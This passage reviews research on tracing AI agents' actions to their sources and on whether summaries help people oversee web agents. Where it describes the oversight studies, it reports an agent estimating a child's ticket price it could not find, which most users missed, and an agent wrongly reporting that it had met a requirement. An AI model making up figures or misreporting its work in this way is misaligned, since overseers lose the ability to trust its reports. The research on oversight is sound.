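Suppose the log-probability of the refund is −9 after the customer's message and −3 once the agent has retrieved the memory. The memory's score is then 6.

The method next scores each sentence within an important step by adding two numbers. "Drop" is how far the log-probability falls when the sentence is removed, and "hold" is the log-probability given that sentence alone minus the log-probability given the whole transcript so far. If removing the sentence about high scores lowers the log-probability from −3 to −7, its drop is 4. If the sentence alone gives −4, its hold is −1, and its total is 3. A sentence with the customer's address might have a drop of 0 and a hold of −6.

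The first stage depends on the order of events, so if two steps contain the same information, the earlier one gets nearly all the credit. A step in which the agent writes that it will issue a refund would also score highly, though it does not explain why the agent made that decision.

Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight transcripts they had constructed. In about 94% of cases, the top-scoring sentence was one that all five human annotators had marked as a likely cause. This figure covers only the second stage. Like SARFA's agreement with chess players, it does not show what caused the model's behaviour.

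Some evidence suggests that the first stage is less reliable. Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,396 questions about agents' actions and included a baseline that appears to use the same kind of score. The baseline ranked the correct source first 26% of the time with one small model and less than 7% of the time with two others. These models were stand-ins for the agent's own model, so the comparison is not entirely fair.

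Their own method also uses small stand-in models, but takes a specific question as input, because one action can have several sources. An agent that cancels a flight may get the reason for cancelling from company policy and the booking number from the customer. On a large subset of the benchmark, the method found the right source 64.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the larger models they prompted, found it 60.4% of the time. They caution that the results describe evidence in the transcript and do not establish what happened inside the agent's model.

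Neither of these two studies tested whether tracing an action to its source helps people predict or judge an agent.

### Did people judge the agents better?

Zhang, Hwang and Nam did test HANSEL on people. Fourteen participants checked eight web-agent answers, four of them wrong, and corrected any mistakes they found. They used HANSEL for half the tasks and had the agent's answer and links to its sources for the other half. They could see the full list of steps in both conditions.

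People who reached the right answer took 130 seconds on average with HANSEL and 168 without it (p < 0.001). They were right in 82.1% of tasks with HANSEL and 75.0% without, not a significant difference. When the agent was wrong, they were right in 67.9% and 60.7% of tasks. But their confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 on a seven-point scale (p < 0.001). Some participants checked only that the agent had taken the steps they expected, and then accepted its answer.

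The selection of pages may explain only part of the time saved. HANSEL also restored each page with the agent's filters in place, so people did not have to repeat its searches, and no group saw the selected pages without this feature.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found a similar pattern. They ran three experiments, each with twelve people, on an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, people used the agent's ordinary display of its steps. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent estimated a child's ticket price because it could not find the real one, and only three of the people noticed.

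The second experiment compared three kinds of summary. People recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The ranking is uncertain because the tasks differed between the three. But people who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and a flowchart can show a sensible plan without revealing a mistake in carrying it out.

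In the third experiment, the researchers linked the checklist to the full list of steps. People judged 77% of answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the ordinary one, a negligible difference. They seemed to find errors faster with the new display, though the uncertainty range includes no effect. When they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.82 out of 7 with the new display and 3.64 with the ordinary one.

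The researchers wrote these summaries by hand, so the lack of improvement wasn't caused by a program picking the wrong steps. However, they deliberately repeated the agent's own account, so the checklist showed a green tick even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. People in both conditions could also search the web themselves, which may have made the difference between the two displays smaller than it would be in everyday use.

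In both studies, people judged work the agent had already finished. They were not asked to predict what the agent would do next or to decide which tasks to trust it with.
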